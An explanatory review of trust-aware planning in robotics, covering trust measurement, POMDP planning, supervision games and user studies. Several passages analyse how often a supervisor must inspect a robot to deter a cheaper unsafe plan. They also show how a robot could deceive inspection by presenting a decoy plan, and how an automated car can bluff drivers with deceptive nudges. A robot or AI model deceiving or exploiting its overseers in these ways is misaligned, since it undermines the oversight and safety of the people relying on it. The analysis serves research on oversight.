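# How AI systems and robots can plan around human trust in one-off and repeated interaction

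## What does it mean for a machine to take human trust into account?

Trust-aware planning is an area of robotics and AI research about machines that can do their job only if people let them. In a table-clearing study reported in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), the robot could handle every object on the table, but inexperienced participants were afraid that the wine glass would fall and stopped the arm. A planner that considers only the robot's skill would send the arm back to the glass. A trust-aware planner also estimates the person's trust and uses that estimate to predict how the person will respond to each possible action and how each outcome will change their trust.

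Too much trust is also a problem. If the robot is likely to drop the glass, the team does better when the person steps in, but a person who trusts the robot too much will not step in. Similarly, advice is useful only if it is good and somebody follows it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of this research follows *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) in defining trust as a person's attitude that a machine will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Trust hardly matters without the uncertainty or the possible harm. For example, a person needs little trust to let a robot carry an empty cardboard box.

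A person relies on a machine when they let it act, leave it unwatched or follow its advice. Earlier writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to become vulnerable, or the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See distinguished these meanings using a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. In this framework, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and many things can prevent trust from leading to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

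People also rely on machines they do not trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students rated human experts as more trustworthy than AI systems but turned to AI anyway. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability and distrust falls short of it. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the corresponding failures of behaviour misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast,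 operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Like those operators, the person who protects a wine glass from a capable robot trusts the machine too little.

On this view, trust and reliance should track the machine's capability under the conditions users actually meet, so more trust is not in itself a good result. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes this point about explainable AI. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust differs between good machines and poor ones; someone who rates their trust in a robot 5 out of 7 whether it succeeds 60% or 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function; a person might trust the robot with bottles but not with glasses. Most of the planning models reduce all of this to a single number, which Chen and colleagues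 list as a limitation of their own model.

### How researchers measure trust

The usual instrument in these experiments is a short questionnaire that the researcher Muir developed for automation. It has four questions:

- To what extent can the person predict the robot's behaviour from moment to moment?
- To what extent can they count on it to do its job?
- How much faith do they have that it will cope with similar situations in the future?
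- How much do they trust it overall?

Chen and colleagues had participants answer on a seven-point scale after every object and averaged the answers into one score from 1 to 7. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray had earlier tested such ratings on operators of a simulated process-control plant and found that the ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. A Muir score therefore probably reflects doubts about a robot's skill better than doubts about whose interests the robot serves.

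A working robot cannot give people a questionnaire after each action, so it has to infer trust from their behaviour. The two behaviours that matter most here are monitoring (watching the robot) and intervention (stopping it). Zahedi (2023), in *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction*, tested how well monitoring matches scores on the Muir questionnaire. In each of ten rounds, 62 students chose between watching a robot and labelling images for an extra 100 points. Those who labelled images lost 200 points if the robot then failed. Zahedi rescaled the Muir scores from 0 to 1, divided the range into four equal bands, and estimated the probability of monitoring in each. From lowest to highest trust, the estimates were 0.673, 0.628, 0.565 and 0.282.

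People watch less when they trust more, though most of the drop comes in the top band of trust scores. The correlation between trust and monitoring was also weak, at −0.21, so trust scores account for only about 4% of the variation in the choice to watch. A robot can therefore infer little about a person's trust from seeing them look away once. Zahedi reports the degrees of freedom that would result if every observation had entered the test twice, which would leave the correlation unchanged but make it look more certain than it is.

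Monitoring may be an even worse guide to trust outside supervision tasks. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that chatbot users may check answers routinely, whatever their level of trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and argue that trust scores from questionnaires do not show whether people accept the right advice and reject the wrong advice. An adviser that is correct 80% of the time may deserve considerable trust, but someone who follows it every time still over-relies on it in one case out of five. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), studies nonetheless measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people agree with the machine.

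### Three parts of a trust-aware planner

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) divides trust-aware planning into three parts, a division that fits nearly all the sequential models. The trust dynamics model is a rule for how trust changes after each thing the machine does, typically rising after a success and falling after a failure. The trust-behaviour model is a rule for how a person's level of trust affects whether they monitor the machine, intervene or follow its advice. In one of the simplest, used in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and colleagues, 2023), the person follows a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust. At a trust of 0.7, they follow it seven times in ten and otherwise choose for themselves. The planner uses both rules to look ahead and choose the machine's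 actions.

In principle, a person's next reaction could depend on everything that has happened so far, but the number of possible histories grows with every step until planning becomes intractable. Chen and colleagues therefore use trust as a compact stand-in for that history. This is a strong assumption, because it implies that two people who reach the same level of trust by different routes, one after steady success and the other after a failure and a recovery, will respond to the robot's next move in the same way.

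### Planning over several steps

The standard tool for making decisions in sequence is the Markov decision process (MDP), which AI researchers adopted from operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by the states the world can be in, the actions available to the machine, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation.

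Suppose a warehouse robot works beside one person, whose trust in it is either low or high. In each round, the robot can try to move a sturdy parcel, worth 1 point, or a fragile one, worth 3. A person with high trust lets the robot move either. A person with low trust lets it move the sturdy parcel but stops it from taking the fragile one, in which case the robot earns nothing that round. Low trust becomes high when the person sees the robot move a sturdy parcel, but doesn't change when the person stops the robot. If the robot could observe trust directly, this would be a Markov decision process (MDP), and the best policy would be to move the sturdy parcel when trust is low and the fragile one when trust is high.

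But the machine cannot observe trust directly. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which part of the state is hidden. The machine must infer that part from observations, here from whether the person steps in. It keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden state. Suppose the robot believes that low and high trust are equally likely. With one round left, the fragile parcel is worth 1.5 points on average and the sturdy one 1, so the robot should try the fragile parcel.

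With two rounds left, the better first choice changes from the fragile parcel to the sturdy one. If the robot starts with the sturdy parcel, it earns 1 point, trust is then certainly high, and the fragile parcel earns 3 more, for a total of 4. If it starts with the fragile parcel, half the time the person permits it and the robot earns 6 points over the two rounds. The other half of the time, the person stops it, so the robot learns that trust is low and earns only 1 point by moving a sturdy parcel in the second round. The average is 3.5. The only difference from the one-round case is the horizon, the number of future rounds that the planner takes into account. The person and the robot's initial belief about their trust are the same.

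A discount factor has a similar but more gradual effect. It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each round of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, starting with the sturdy parcel still scores higher, at 3.7 against 3.3. Below 0.5, the robot should start with the fragile parcel, because the benefit of higher trust arrives too late to count for much. Chen and colleagues used 0.99, at which a reward four steps away keeps about 96% of its value.

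Attempting the fragile parcel both advances the job and tests the person's trust. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since every action can do some of each. Real people give noisier answers than the person in the warehouse, so beliefs about their trust usually change gradually. If a trusting person allows the attempt nine times in ten and a distrustful person three times in ten, a single permission raises the probability of high trust from 0.5 to 0.75, before the outcome has any effect.

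### Games

In the warehouse example, the person reacts by a fixed rule, whereas game theory treats the person as a second decision-maker with their own preferences. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) sets out the basic terms. Each player can choose a pure strategy, which is a definite course of action, or a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

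Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. *Spike-based Decision Learning of Nash Equilibria in Two-Player Games* describes one, the inspector game, in which an employee would rather not work and an employer must pay to inspect. Suppose the wage is 4, an inspection costs the employer 1, the employee would give up 1 to avoid the effort of working, and an employee caught idle loses the wage. If the employer never inspects, the employee idles. If the employee idles, the employer gains by inspecting. If the employer always inspects, the employee works, so the employer saves money by no longer inspecting, and the employee idles again.

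The solution is for both to randomise. When the employer inspects a quarter of the time, the employee expects 3 from working (the wage less the effort) and 3 from idling (a three-in-four chance of keeping a wage of 4). When the employee idles a quarter of the time, an inspection saves the employer 1 on average, which is what it costs. At these rates, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019), in *To Monitor Or Not*, applied this kind of reasoning to a supervisor and an unfamiliar robot, and presented their game as a first step towards repeated games.

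The two traditions meet in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019). The paper starts from a two-player game and shows that the game becomes an MDP, with the robot as the only decision-maker, when the human is of a trusting type whose actions the robot can predict.

### Steps, sessions and series

A single interaction is one encounter with no shared past and no planned future, so trust cannot be built for later use. Zahedi observes that the supervisor then has no warranted trust to rely on, and that the conventional advice is to watch the whole time, which takes a lot of effort. In a repeated interaction, the outcome of each encounter changes how much the person trusts the machine at the start of the next. Most of the tools for single interactions come from game theory, and most of those for repeated interactions come from sequential planning.

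The boundary between one-off and repeated interaction is not sharp, because one session can contain many steps. In the study by Chen and colleagues, participants had not met the robot before and met it for only one task. But that task involved five objects, and people updated their trust after each one, so what the robot did with the first bottle could affect what happened to the glass. In the game described by Sengupta and colleagues, by contrast, the robot commits to a whole plan and the supervisor commits to a way of watching it. The plan may involve dozens of movements, but the model does not let trust change between them.

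## How can a single encounter be modelled as a game of trust?

A person who meets a machine for the first time cannot judge it by its record, so a model of the encounter has to start from what each side could gain or lose. Economists study the same problem between people with an investment game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe presented in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). Two anonymous players each receive $10 and play once. The first decides how much to send to the second, the experimenters triple that amount, and the second decides how much to send back. Berg and colleagues chose this design to rule out reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment, so the first player can only guess what the second will do.

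If both players care only about their own money, the second player does best by returning nothing. The first player can foresee this and so sends nothing. Each leaves with $10, although they could have shared $40 if the first player had sent everything.

According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a handbook summary of the experiment, 30 of the 32 first players sent money anyway, and the average was $5.16. On average, first players got back about 50 cents less than they had sent. The amounts second players returned varied widely. Of the 28 whose partner had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent.

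In another version, new players first read a report of what the previous 32 pairs had done. The average amount sent hardly changed, at $5.36, but second players repaid more, and first players now made an average profit of $1.10. Information about how a group behaves may partly replace experience with a particular partner, though the rise in repayments was significant only at the 10% level. FORRT's replication database entry, *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, lists one repeat of the experiment, by Ortmann and colleagues in 2000, and records it as successful.

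Players may also send money for reasons other than trust. Cox pointed out in *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (2004) that studies using a single game implicitly assume players are neither altruistic nor averse to inequality. Someone who would give a stranger $3 with no chance of getting it back is not trusting the stranger with that $3. Cox used three games to separate these motives from trust. The problem is smaller with machines, since few people rely on a robot out of generosity towards it.

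### When does a situation call for trust?

Wagner and Robinette, in *Towards Robots that Trust*, used the logic of such games to develop a test that a robot could apply to other situations. They wanted robots to recognise when a person was taking a risk by relying on them, so that a robot could, for example, warn someone who trusted it too much. They derived five conditions from Lee and See's definition of trust. The "trustor" takes the risk, and the "trustee" is the person or machine the trustor depends on.

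1. The trustee does not act before the trustor, so the trustor cannot be certain what the trustee will do.
2. If the trustor chooses the trusting action, the result depends substantially on the trustee.
3. If the trustor chooses the untrusting action, the result hardly depends on the trustee.
4. The trustor does best if they trust and the trustee acts well, worse if they do not trust, and worst if they trust and the trustee lets them down.
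5. The trustor believes that the trustee is sufficiently likely to act well.

Suppose a player can invest $10 with a second player. The investment triples to $30, and the second player either splits it evenly or keeps it all. The first player gets $15 or nothing by investing, and has $10 by keeping the money, whatever the second player is like. This game satisfies the first four conditions. If a third party guaranteed the $15, investing would no longer require trust.

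To check the conditions against ordinary judgement, Wagner and Robinette had 128 people each read 12 short stories in which one character decides whether to depend on another. When a story met the conditions, 93% of answers agreed that the decision showed trust. When a story did not meet them, only 66% agreed that the decision did not show trust. People disagreed most with the conditions when the result depended entirely on the other character, leaving the trustor no safe alternative. These stories fail the third condition, yet 64% of answers still described the decision as trust when the trustor stood to gain from the other character performing well. People evidently also use the word "trust" for dependence that nobody chose, such as a patient's on a surgeon in an emergency.

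In a second experiment, 120 people navigated a simulated maze with or without a robot guide. Of the 50 who used the robot in a maze with a hidden exit, 74% said they trusted it, compared with 33% of the other 70. This comparison probably overstates the effect of risk, because those 70 included all 28 people who had declined the robot's help. The self-reports are also doubtful. Nine participants said they trusted a robot that had headed away from a visible exit and then stopped, which Wagner and Robinette attributed to a wish to give the socially desirable answer. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2019), Wagner, Robinette and Howard reported that their experiments had partly supported the wider framework and partly conflicted with it.

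The five conditions don't cover what the trustee gains. Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, compare them with the usual definition of a trust game in economics, which also requires temptation, meaning that the trustee must stand to gain by betraying trust. The second player in the investment game is tempted in this sense, but many machines are not. In Razin and Feigh's example, a driver decides whether to use a car's autonomous mode. The car, or the company behind it, gains 30 if the car drives well and loses 50 if it fails. Both outcomes give it an incentive to drive well, so the driver's worry is that the car can't. Standard trust games leave this worry out because they assume the trustee is able to do what it is trusted to do.

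### A supervisor and an unfamiliar robot

A robot whose designers meant no harm may still have a reason to depart from what its supervisor expects. It may serve several people with different requirements, or work for one party while another supervises it. *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving taxi whose supervisor expects the shortest route while the passenger wants to avoid hills. The paper models a single encounter as a game in which the supervisor must decide how closely to monitor such a robot. The journal version, *A Game-Theoretic Model of Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, came out in February 2025.

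In the worked example, a robot has to bring an office worker a coffee from the kitchen and a parcel from reception. The safe plan is to deliver the coffee and then go back down a long corridor for the parcel. The quick plan is to carry both on one tray, which saves the extra trip. Strict supervisors think that the coffee might spill and ruin the parcel, and would stop the robot if they saw it load the tray. Tolerant supervisors consider both plans safe.

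The robot knows which safety requirements a supervisor might have, but not which ones this supervisor has. The game represents this uncertainty with r, the robustness of the easier plan, which is the fraction of possible sets of requirements that the plan satisfies. Here there are two possible sets and the plan satisfies one, so r is 0.5. If r were 1, every supervisor would accept the plan and nobody would need to monitor it.

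The supervisor can inspect the plan before the robot starts, watch the robot carry it out, or do neither.

The robot's payoffs combine three costs:

- Making the plan costs 3.80 for the safe plan and 3.54 for the cheap one.
- Carrying it out costs 14 for the safe plan and 10 for the cheap one.
- Failing to reach the goal, which happens when the supervisor stops the robot, costs 20.

The supervisor incurs costs for monitoring the robot, interrupting it and missing violations. Inspecting the safe plan costs 0.95, and inspecting the cheap plan costs 0.885. Watching the robot carry out the whole safe plan costs 8. Watching the cheap plan costs a strict supervisor only 1.5, because they stop the robot as soon as it puts both items on the tray. Stopping it adds an inconvenience cost of 0.95 at the planning stage or 8 during the delivery. A supervisor who doesn't look has no monitoring cost, but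 a strict one loses 20 if the robot runs the cheap plan, because they are responsible for what it does. Zahedi and colleagues calculated the execution costs with a planning program, but several of the other figures depend on weights they chose.

The table gives the resulting payoffs when the supervisor is strict. The robot's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Supervisor inspects the plan | Supervisor watches the execution | Supervisor does not look |
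|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe plan** | −17.80, −0.95 | −17.80, −8.00 | −17.80, 0 |
| **Cheap plan** | −23.54, −1.835 | −26.54, −9.50 | −13.54, −20 |

If the supervisor checks neither the plan nor the delivery, the robot loses 3.54 for making the cheap plan and 10 for carrying it out, so its payoff is −13.54. If the supervisor inspects the plan and rejects it, the robot loses the 3.54 for planning and a penalty of 20. If the supervisor stops the robot during the delivery, it also loses 3 for the part it completed.

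For a strict supervisor, this situation requires trust in Wagner and Robinette's sense, because the payoff for not looking is either 0 or −20, depending on the robot's plan, while inspecting leads to about the same small loss either way. A tolerant supervisor loses nothing by not looking, whichever plan the robot chooses, so the same situation requires no trust from them.

### Why no pair of fixed choices is stable

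With a strict supervisor, the best replies form a cycle, as in the inspector game. If the robot chooses the safe plan, the supervisor does best by not looking, and the robot then saves 4.26 by switching to the cheap plan. The supervisor's best reply to the cheap plan is to inspect, and the robot then does best by switching back to the safe plan. Watching the execution is never the supervisor's best reply, because inspecting costs less whichever plan the robot chooses. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

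With a tolerant supervisor there is one: the robot runs the cheap plan and nobody looks. Zahedi proves the result separately for the two types of supervisor. Zahedi and colleagues also consider a supervisor who cannot tell in advance whether the robot's cheap plan would break their rules. Such a person should not look if the expected loss from missing a violation is smaller than the expected cost of inspecting:

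(1 − r) × 20 < 0.885 + (1 − r) × 0.95

With these costs, r would have to exceed about 0.95. Zahedi and colleagues consider values this close to 1 unrealistic, because the safe plan and the lower-cost plan would then be almost equally safe.

The strict supervisor's game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium. With the payoffs in the table, the supervisor inspects about 43% of the time and the robot chooses the risky plan about 5% of the time, so about 3 encounters in 100 would end with an unsafe delivery that nobody saw. Zahedi and colleagues reject this kind of solution because a robot that sometimes chooses the risky plan cannot guarantee safety.

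### The trust boundary

Their alternative is for only the supervisor to randomise, and to look often enough that the robot always does better with the safe plan. Let *n* be the probability that the supervisor does not look and *e* the probability that they watch the execution. They inspect the plan with the remaining probability, 1 − *n* − *e*. The robot's expected payoff from the cheap plan is then

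−23.54(1 − *n* − *e*) − 26.54*e* − 13.54*n* = −23.54 + 10*n* − 3*e*.

The safe plan always gives −17.80. The robot therefore keeps to it as long as −17.80 is greater than −23.54 + 10*n* − 3*e*, which simplifies to

10*n* − 3*e* − 5.74 < 0.

The trust boundary is the line where the left-hand side equals zero. A robot that minimises its own costs always chooses the safe plan on one side of this line and the cheap plan on the other.

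If the supervisor never watches the execution, *e* = 0 and *n* must stay below 0.574, so they need to inspect the plan slightly more than 42.6% of the time. Inspecting the safe plan has a cost of 0.95, so the average cost is about 0.40. Inspecting every plan would raise the average to 0.95 without changing the robot's behaviour.

If watching the execution is the only way to monitor, *n* equals 1 − *e*, and the condition requires *e* to be above about 0.328. Zahedi and colleagues used this figure of roughly 33% in their human studies, where they merged the two kinds of monitoring into one. The figure is lower than 43% because the robot loses more when the supervisor stops it halfway. But watching has a cost of 8 each time, so the average cost is about 2.62. Mixing the two kinds of monitoring doesn't help, because each time the supervisor watches, they can skip only about 1.3 inspections, which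 saves 1.24.

The percentages can be calculated more quickly from the robot's gains and losses. The cheap plan saves the robot 4.26 when nobody looks. If a strict supervisor inspects it, the robot ends up 10 worse off than if nobody had looked, so inspection deters it once the probability of inspection exceeds 4.26/10, or about 43%. For watching, the loss is 13, so the threshold is 4.26/13, or about 33%. A supervisor can look less often if the cheap plan saves the robot little or if the robot loses a lot when caught.

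The supervisor's own losses do not affect where the boundary lies, so someone who would lose 20,000 from an unseen violation gets the same recommended inspection rate as someone who would lose 20. That is reasonable if the robot's payoffs are exactly right, but the lowest safe rate is on the boundary and leaves no margin for error. For example, if the penalty for failing were 15 instead of 20, the required inspection rate would be 85%.

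The assumption of pure self-interest predicted people's behaviour badly in the investment game. It is more plausible for a robot, because a planning program minimises whatever cost function its designers give it. It is less clear that the robot has the information the calculation requires.

### What the boundary takes for granted

The first difficulty with the model is that Zahedi and colleagues calculate the boundary from the strict supervisor's payoffs alone, although they assume the robot doesn't know which type of supervisor it faces. If the robot considers both types equally likely, an inspection has only an even chance of stopping the cheap plan. The robot's expected loss from an inspection then falls from 10 to 5, so the supervisor has to inspect about 85% of the time.

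At the recommended inspection probability of 43%, this uncertain robot would do better with the cheap plan, at an average cost of about 15.7 against 17.8. A strict supervisor who followed the recommendation would miss the violation more than half the time. If r were above 0.574, even certain inspection wouldn't deter the robot from the cheap plan, because it would be likely enough to meet a supervisor who didn't mind. A strict supervisor who can communicate with the robot could solve the problem by telling it that they object to the shared tray. Inspecting with 43% probability would then be enough, because the robot would know that it faces a strict supervisor.

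The robot also has to know how often the supervisor monitors, because only the rate it expects can deter it. Suppose a strict supervisor plans to inspect 60% of the time but the robot expects 30%. The robot calculates that the cheap plan has an expected cost of 16.54, which is lower than the safe plan's, so it chooses the cheap plan. A robot could estimate the true rate from experience over many encounters, but in a single encounter somebody has to tell it the rate.

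The supervisor's announced inspection rate must also be credible. Once the robot has settled on the safe plan, inspecting it achieves nothing, and the supervisor could save 0.40 by skipping the inspection. A robot that foresees this will abandon the safe plan. The boundary therefore works only if the supervisor can commit to a rate in advance. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

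The supervisor benefits considerably from being able to commit to an inspection rate. In the mixed equilibrium, where neither side can commit, the strict supervisor's expected cost is about 0.99, slightly more than the cost of inspecting every time. But the robot would find it hard to verify a commitment in a one-off encounter, because it sees one inspection or none, and either is consistent with almost any rate. A program that schedules inspections at random, at a published rate, might be more convincing than a person's promise.

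Finally, Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot never shows the supervisor one plan and then runs another. The low cost of monitoring depends on this assumption. If the robot could show the safe plan at no extra cost and then carry both items on one tray, inspecting plans would not deter it. The supervisor would have to watch the delivery about a third of the time, at an average cost of 2.62, more than six times the cost of inspection. Even if preparing a decoy plan cost the robot the full 3.80, its total cost would be 17.34 when nobody watched the delivery. That is below the 17.80 of the safe plan, so the robot would have a small incentive to deceive even a supervisor who inspected every plan.

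Zahedi and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that the robot is not malicious, but a robot can exploit people's trust without malice. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* considers people who infer a robot's objective by assuming that it chooses the best actions for that objective. A robot that accounts for this can exploit their assumption because doing so serves its objective more efficiently. A safer basis for plan inspection would be software that prevents the robot from running any plan except the one the supervisor approved.

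### Trust as accepted risk

The supervision game produces advice for the human. The robot compares the costs of two plans without estimating anyone's trust or trying to change it. The game represents trust only as the risk that the supervisor accepts. This risk is lowest when the supervisor inspects the plan, because they can reject it before the robot moves, and highest when they do not look.

The model has no variable for the supervisor's attitude towards the robot, so two people with the same payoffs get the same advice whatever they think of it. In the terms used so far, the game is about reliance. *Game-theoretic Model of Trust to Infer Human's Observation Strategy of Robot Behavior* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2021) describes the result as a way to supervise the robot without having to trust it. This suits a first encounter, but it is less useful for a robot that needs to predict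 what a particular person will do, because people with the same payoffs may monitor very differently.

### A car that signals to a driver with fixed trust

A model can instead represent trust as a constant number. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong, 2025) does this for an automated car and a human driver who reach an intersection at the same time. The car commits to a strategy and the driver responds.

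The method, Bayesian persuasion, comes from economics. A sender announces in advance how its signals will depend on the facts, and a receiver who knows this rule updates their beliefs and acts. The usual example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The judge believes 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Half of those implicated are then guilty, so the judge convicts all of them. This raises the conviction rate to 60%, even though the judge knows how the investigation works.

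At the intersection, the car signals by nudging forward. It plans to go 20% of the time and to stop otherwise. The driver can drive on or wait until the way is clear. Driving on gives the driver a payoff of 1 if the car stops and −3 if it goes. Waiting gives −1 if the car stops and 0 if it goes. With these payoffs, the driver waits if they believe the car is at least 40% likely to go.

Trust determines how far a nudge changes the driver's belief. Peng and colleagues represent it by a number between 0 and 1, written θ:

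new belief = (1 − θ) × prior belief + θ × belief of someone who fully trusts the signal

The driver ignores the nudge at θ = 0 and updates exactly as probability theory prescribes at θ = 1. Even a nudge that proved the car was going would raise the driver's belief only to 0.2 + 0.8θ, so θ must be at least 0.25 for that belief to reach 40%. Below that value of θ, no signal can persuade the driver to wait, and the car should fall back on a safe default such as always giving way.

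When trust is above the threshold of 0.25, the car can sometimes bluff. Peng and colleagues set θ to 0.6 in their simulation. The car always nudges when it intends to go, and by their formula it can also nudge in about 22% of the cases in which it intends to stop. Nearly half of all nudges come from a car that is about to stop, but the signal is still just strong enough to make the driver wait. The formula allows more bluffing as trust rises, from none at the threshold to 37.5% of the stopping cases at full trust.

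Because a real driver would not know these percentages, Peng and colleagues choose the length of the nudge so that a driver's intuition leads to the same belief as the announced rule would. They assume that a longer nudge looks more like the start of a real move. At θ = 0.6, the right length is 1.64 units on a scale from 0 to 2.

The design was tested on a simulated figure-of-eight track with eight automated cars and eight simulated human drivers. Without signals there were no collisions, but the automated cars kept giving way and traffic backed up. A version that wrongly assumed full trust used a nudge of 1.45 units, which was too short to persuade drivers whose trust was 0.6. Both vehicles then drove on, and 20.3% of crossings ended in a collision. With the correct value of θ there were no collisions, and drivers waited in 38% of crossings. If the car had nudged only when it intended to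 go, drivers would have waited in 20%. The experiment shows what would happen if people followed the belief rule exactly, as the simulated drivers did, but it does not test whether people follow it.

This model includes a level of trust, θ, which directly affects what the machine does. The supervision game has no such variable. But the car has to know θ in advance, and nothing that happens at the intersection changes it. Peng and colleagues suggest starting from a population average and learning each driver's trust over repeated encounters. They don't model trust that changes after each outcome, which they leave to future work.

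This omission matters because the design is meant to keep its influence over repeated encounters. A driver who waits for a nudging car and then sees it stop has lost time for nothing, and the design makes this happen after almost half of all nudges. Such drivers would probably trust the nudge less afterwards. The design also sets the rate of bluffing so that a driver with a trust of exactly 0.6 is only just willing to wait. If their trust fell to 0.55, a nudge would raise their estimate of the chance that the car will pull out to only about 38%, and they would drive on. A car still using a value of 0.6 would predict that they would wait and, whenever it intended to go, would pull out in front of them.

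## How do people treat an unfamiliar robot in a first encounter?

Sengupta and colleagues assume that no trust exists in a one-off encounter and use the supervision game to calculate how much monitoring a strict supervisor then needs to do. Zahedi reports two studies of whether people work out that amount on their own and whether advice helps. Other experiments have measured how readily people rely on an unfamiliar robot.

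### Supervising a robot for an hour

In the first study, 32 engineering graduate students played a student who had to monitor a delivery robot for an hour but could spend any part of that time grading exam papers for money. The researchers told them what they would gain or lose under each of the robot's plans, and warned that the robot might choose the riskier plan if they watched too little. Each student chose a number of minutes to watch rather than a probability, because mixed strategies are hard to interpret. The best choice was to watch for 0.327 of the hour, or just under 20 minutes, which is the trust boundary for a supervisor who can only watch the delivery.

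On the first of five trials, 18 students watched longer than necessary, five came close to the best choice, and nine watched so little that the robot chose the risky plan and failed. The students learned their score after each trial, and by the last two trials few still watched for less than a quarter of the hour or more than three quarters. But their choices on the final trial still differed significantly from the best choice (p = 0.005), and Zahedi estimates that about 45% of students never came within five percentage points of it.

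A student who watches for too long loses only some grading income, but one who watches too little loses the whole delivery. A student who isn't sure where the threshold lies should therefore watch for more than 20 minutes. The 18 who did so may have been cautious about the threshold rather than especially distrustful of the robot.

Other students took more risks. Fifteen had high average scores but sometimes monitored the robot so little that it switched to the risky plan. Sengupta and colleagues caution that people may gamble more freely in a playful setting, where no real money or reputation is at stake. Most students finished the study within five minutes.

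Of the 31 students who answered a question about software that would calculate the best monitoring strategy, 24 said they would use it.

### Telling supervisors how long to watch

The second study tested whether such advice helps. Twenty-six students watched a simulated delivery step by step and could stop watching at any point to label images for points. The safe plan had 29 steps. Students earned nothing if they watched all of them and 200 points if they labelled images throughout. If they stopped watching too early and the robot ran the risky plan, they lost 200 points. Half of the students were advised to watch at least 10 steps, and the other half received no advice. Both groups played seven rounds.

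A student who watched exactly 10 steps earned about 131 points by labelling images during the other 19. Watching an eleventh step reduced that by about 7 points, and stopping after nine incurred the 200-point penalty.

Over the seven rounds, the two groups monitored for significantly different lengths of time (p = 0.015). In the final round, the group without advice still differed from the optimum (p = 0.004), while the advised group was statistically equivalent to it. Zahedi counted a difference of up to 2.5 steps as equivalent, and the advised group's 90% confidence interval ran from 1.3 steps below the optimum to 2.4 above it. The margin is the same in both directions, although a supervisor who watches 8 steps triggers the risky plan and one who watches 12 loses only about 14 points.

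The study mainly shows that people will follow a simple instruction. Students without advice probably had to find the threshold by trial and error, because it depends on the robot's costs and the table of points showed only the students' own gains and losses.

### Repeated trials of a one-off encounter

Both samples were small, with 13 students in each group of the second study, and all participants came from one university. The designs also fit the theory poorly. People can't learn from feedback in a one-off encounter, so only the first trial of the first study resembles one.

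The rules of the second study also made it a repeated interaction. If a student watched too little in one round, the robot could run the risky plan again in the next, and the student would lose 40 points even if they watched for long enough that time. Zahedi acknowledges that several rounds, unlike a single encounter, give people a chance to improve.

The simulated robot also responded to how long each student actually watched, so the studies do not test whether a supervisor could make a monitoring rate known and credible in advance.

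The researchers warned every participant that the robot might misbehave, which is the results' greatest limitation as evidence about initial trust. The results show how people supervise a robot they have been told to suspect, but not what people assume about an unfamiliar robot when nobody warns them.

### Choosing an unfamiliar guide

Wagner and Robinette's experiments testing their five conditions for trust come closer to answering that. The conditions matched 77% of people's answers about short stories and 70% of participants' reports in a simulated maze. The correlation for yes-or-no answers, which is 1 when the conditions and people's judgements always agree and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.592 for the stories and 0.406 for the maze.

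These correlations measure whether people recognise a situation that calls for trust, not how readily they rely on a robot. In the maze experiment, participants had to find a hidden exit and could choose to use a robot guide. They were told beforehand that people typically survived with a good robot and typically died with a bad one, while about half of those who went alone survived, so using the robot made sense only for someone who thought it more likely to be good than bad. Of the 120 participants, 92 chose to use it. Most evidently gave the robot the benefit of the doubt, much as most first players in the investment game sent money to a stranger.

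People's willingness to follow the robot depended on the stakes. In related maze experiments that Wagner and colleagues describe, some participants could earn a $1 bonus for finding the exit quickly, while others had to save their simulated character's life. People were 15% less likely to follow the robot in the first round when a life was at stake. After the robot had guided them badly once, they became 50% less likely to follow it in the emergency and 30% less likely in the bonus version. Some of those playing for the bonus no longer trusted the robot but still used it because they thought it was better than no guide.

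### Following a robot through smoke

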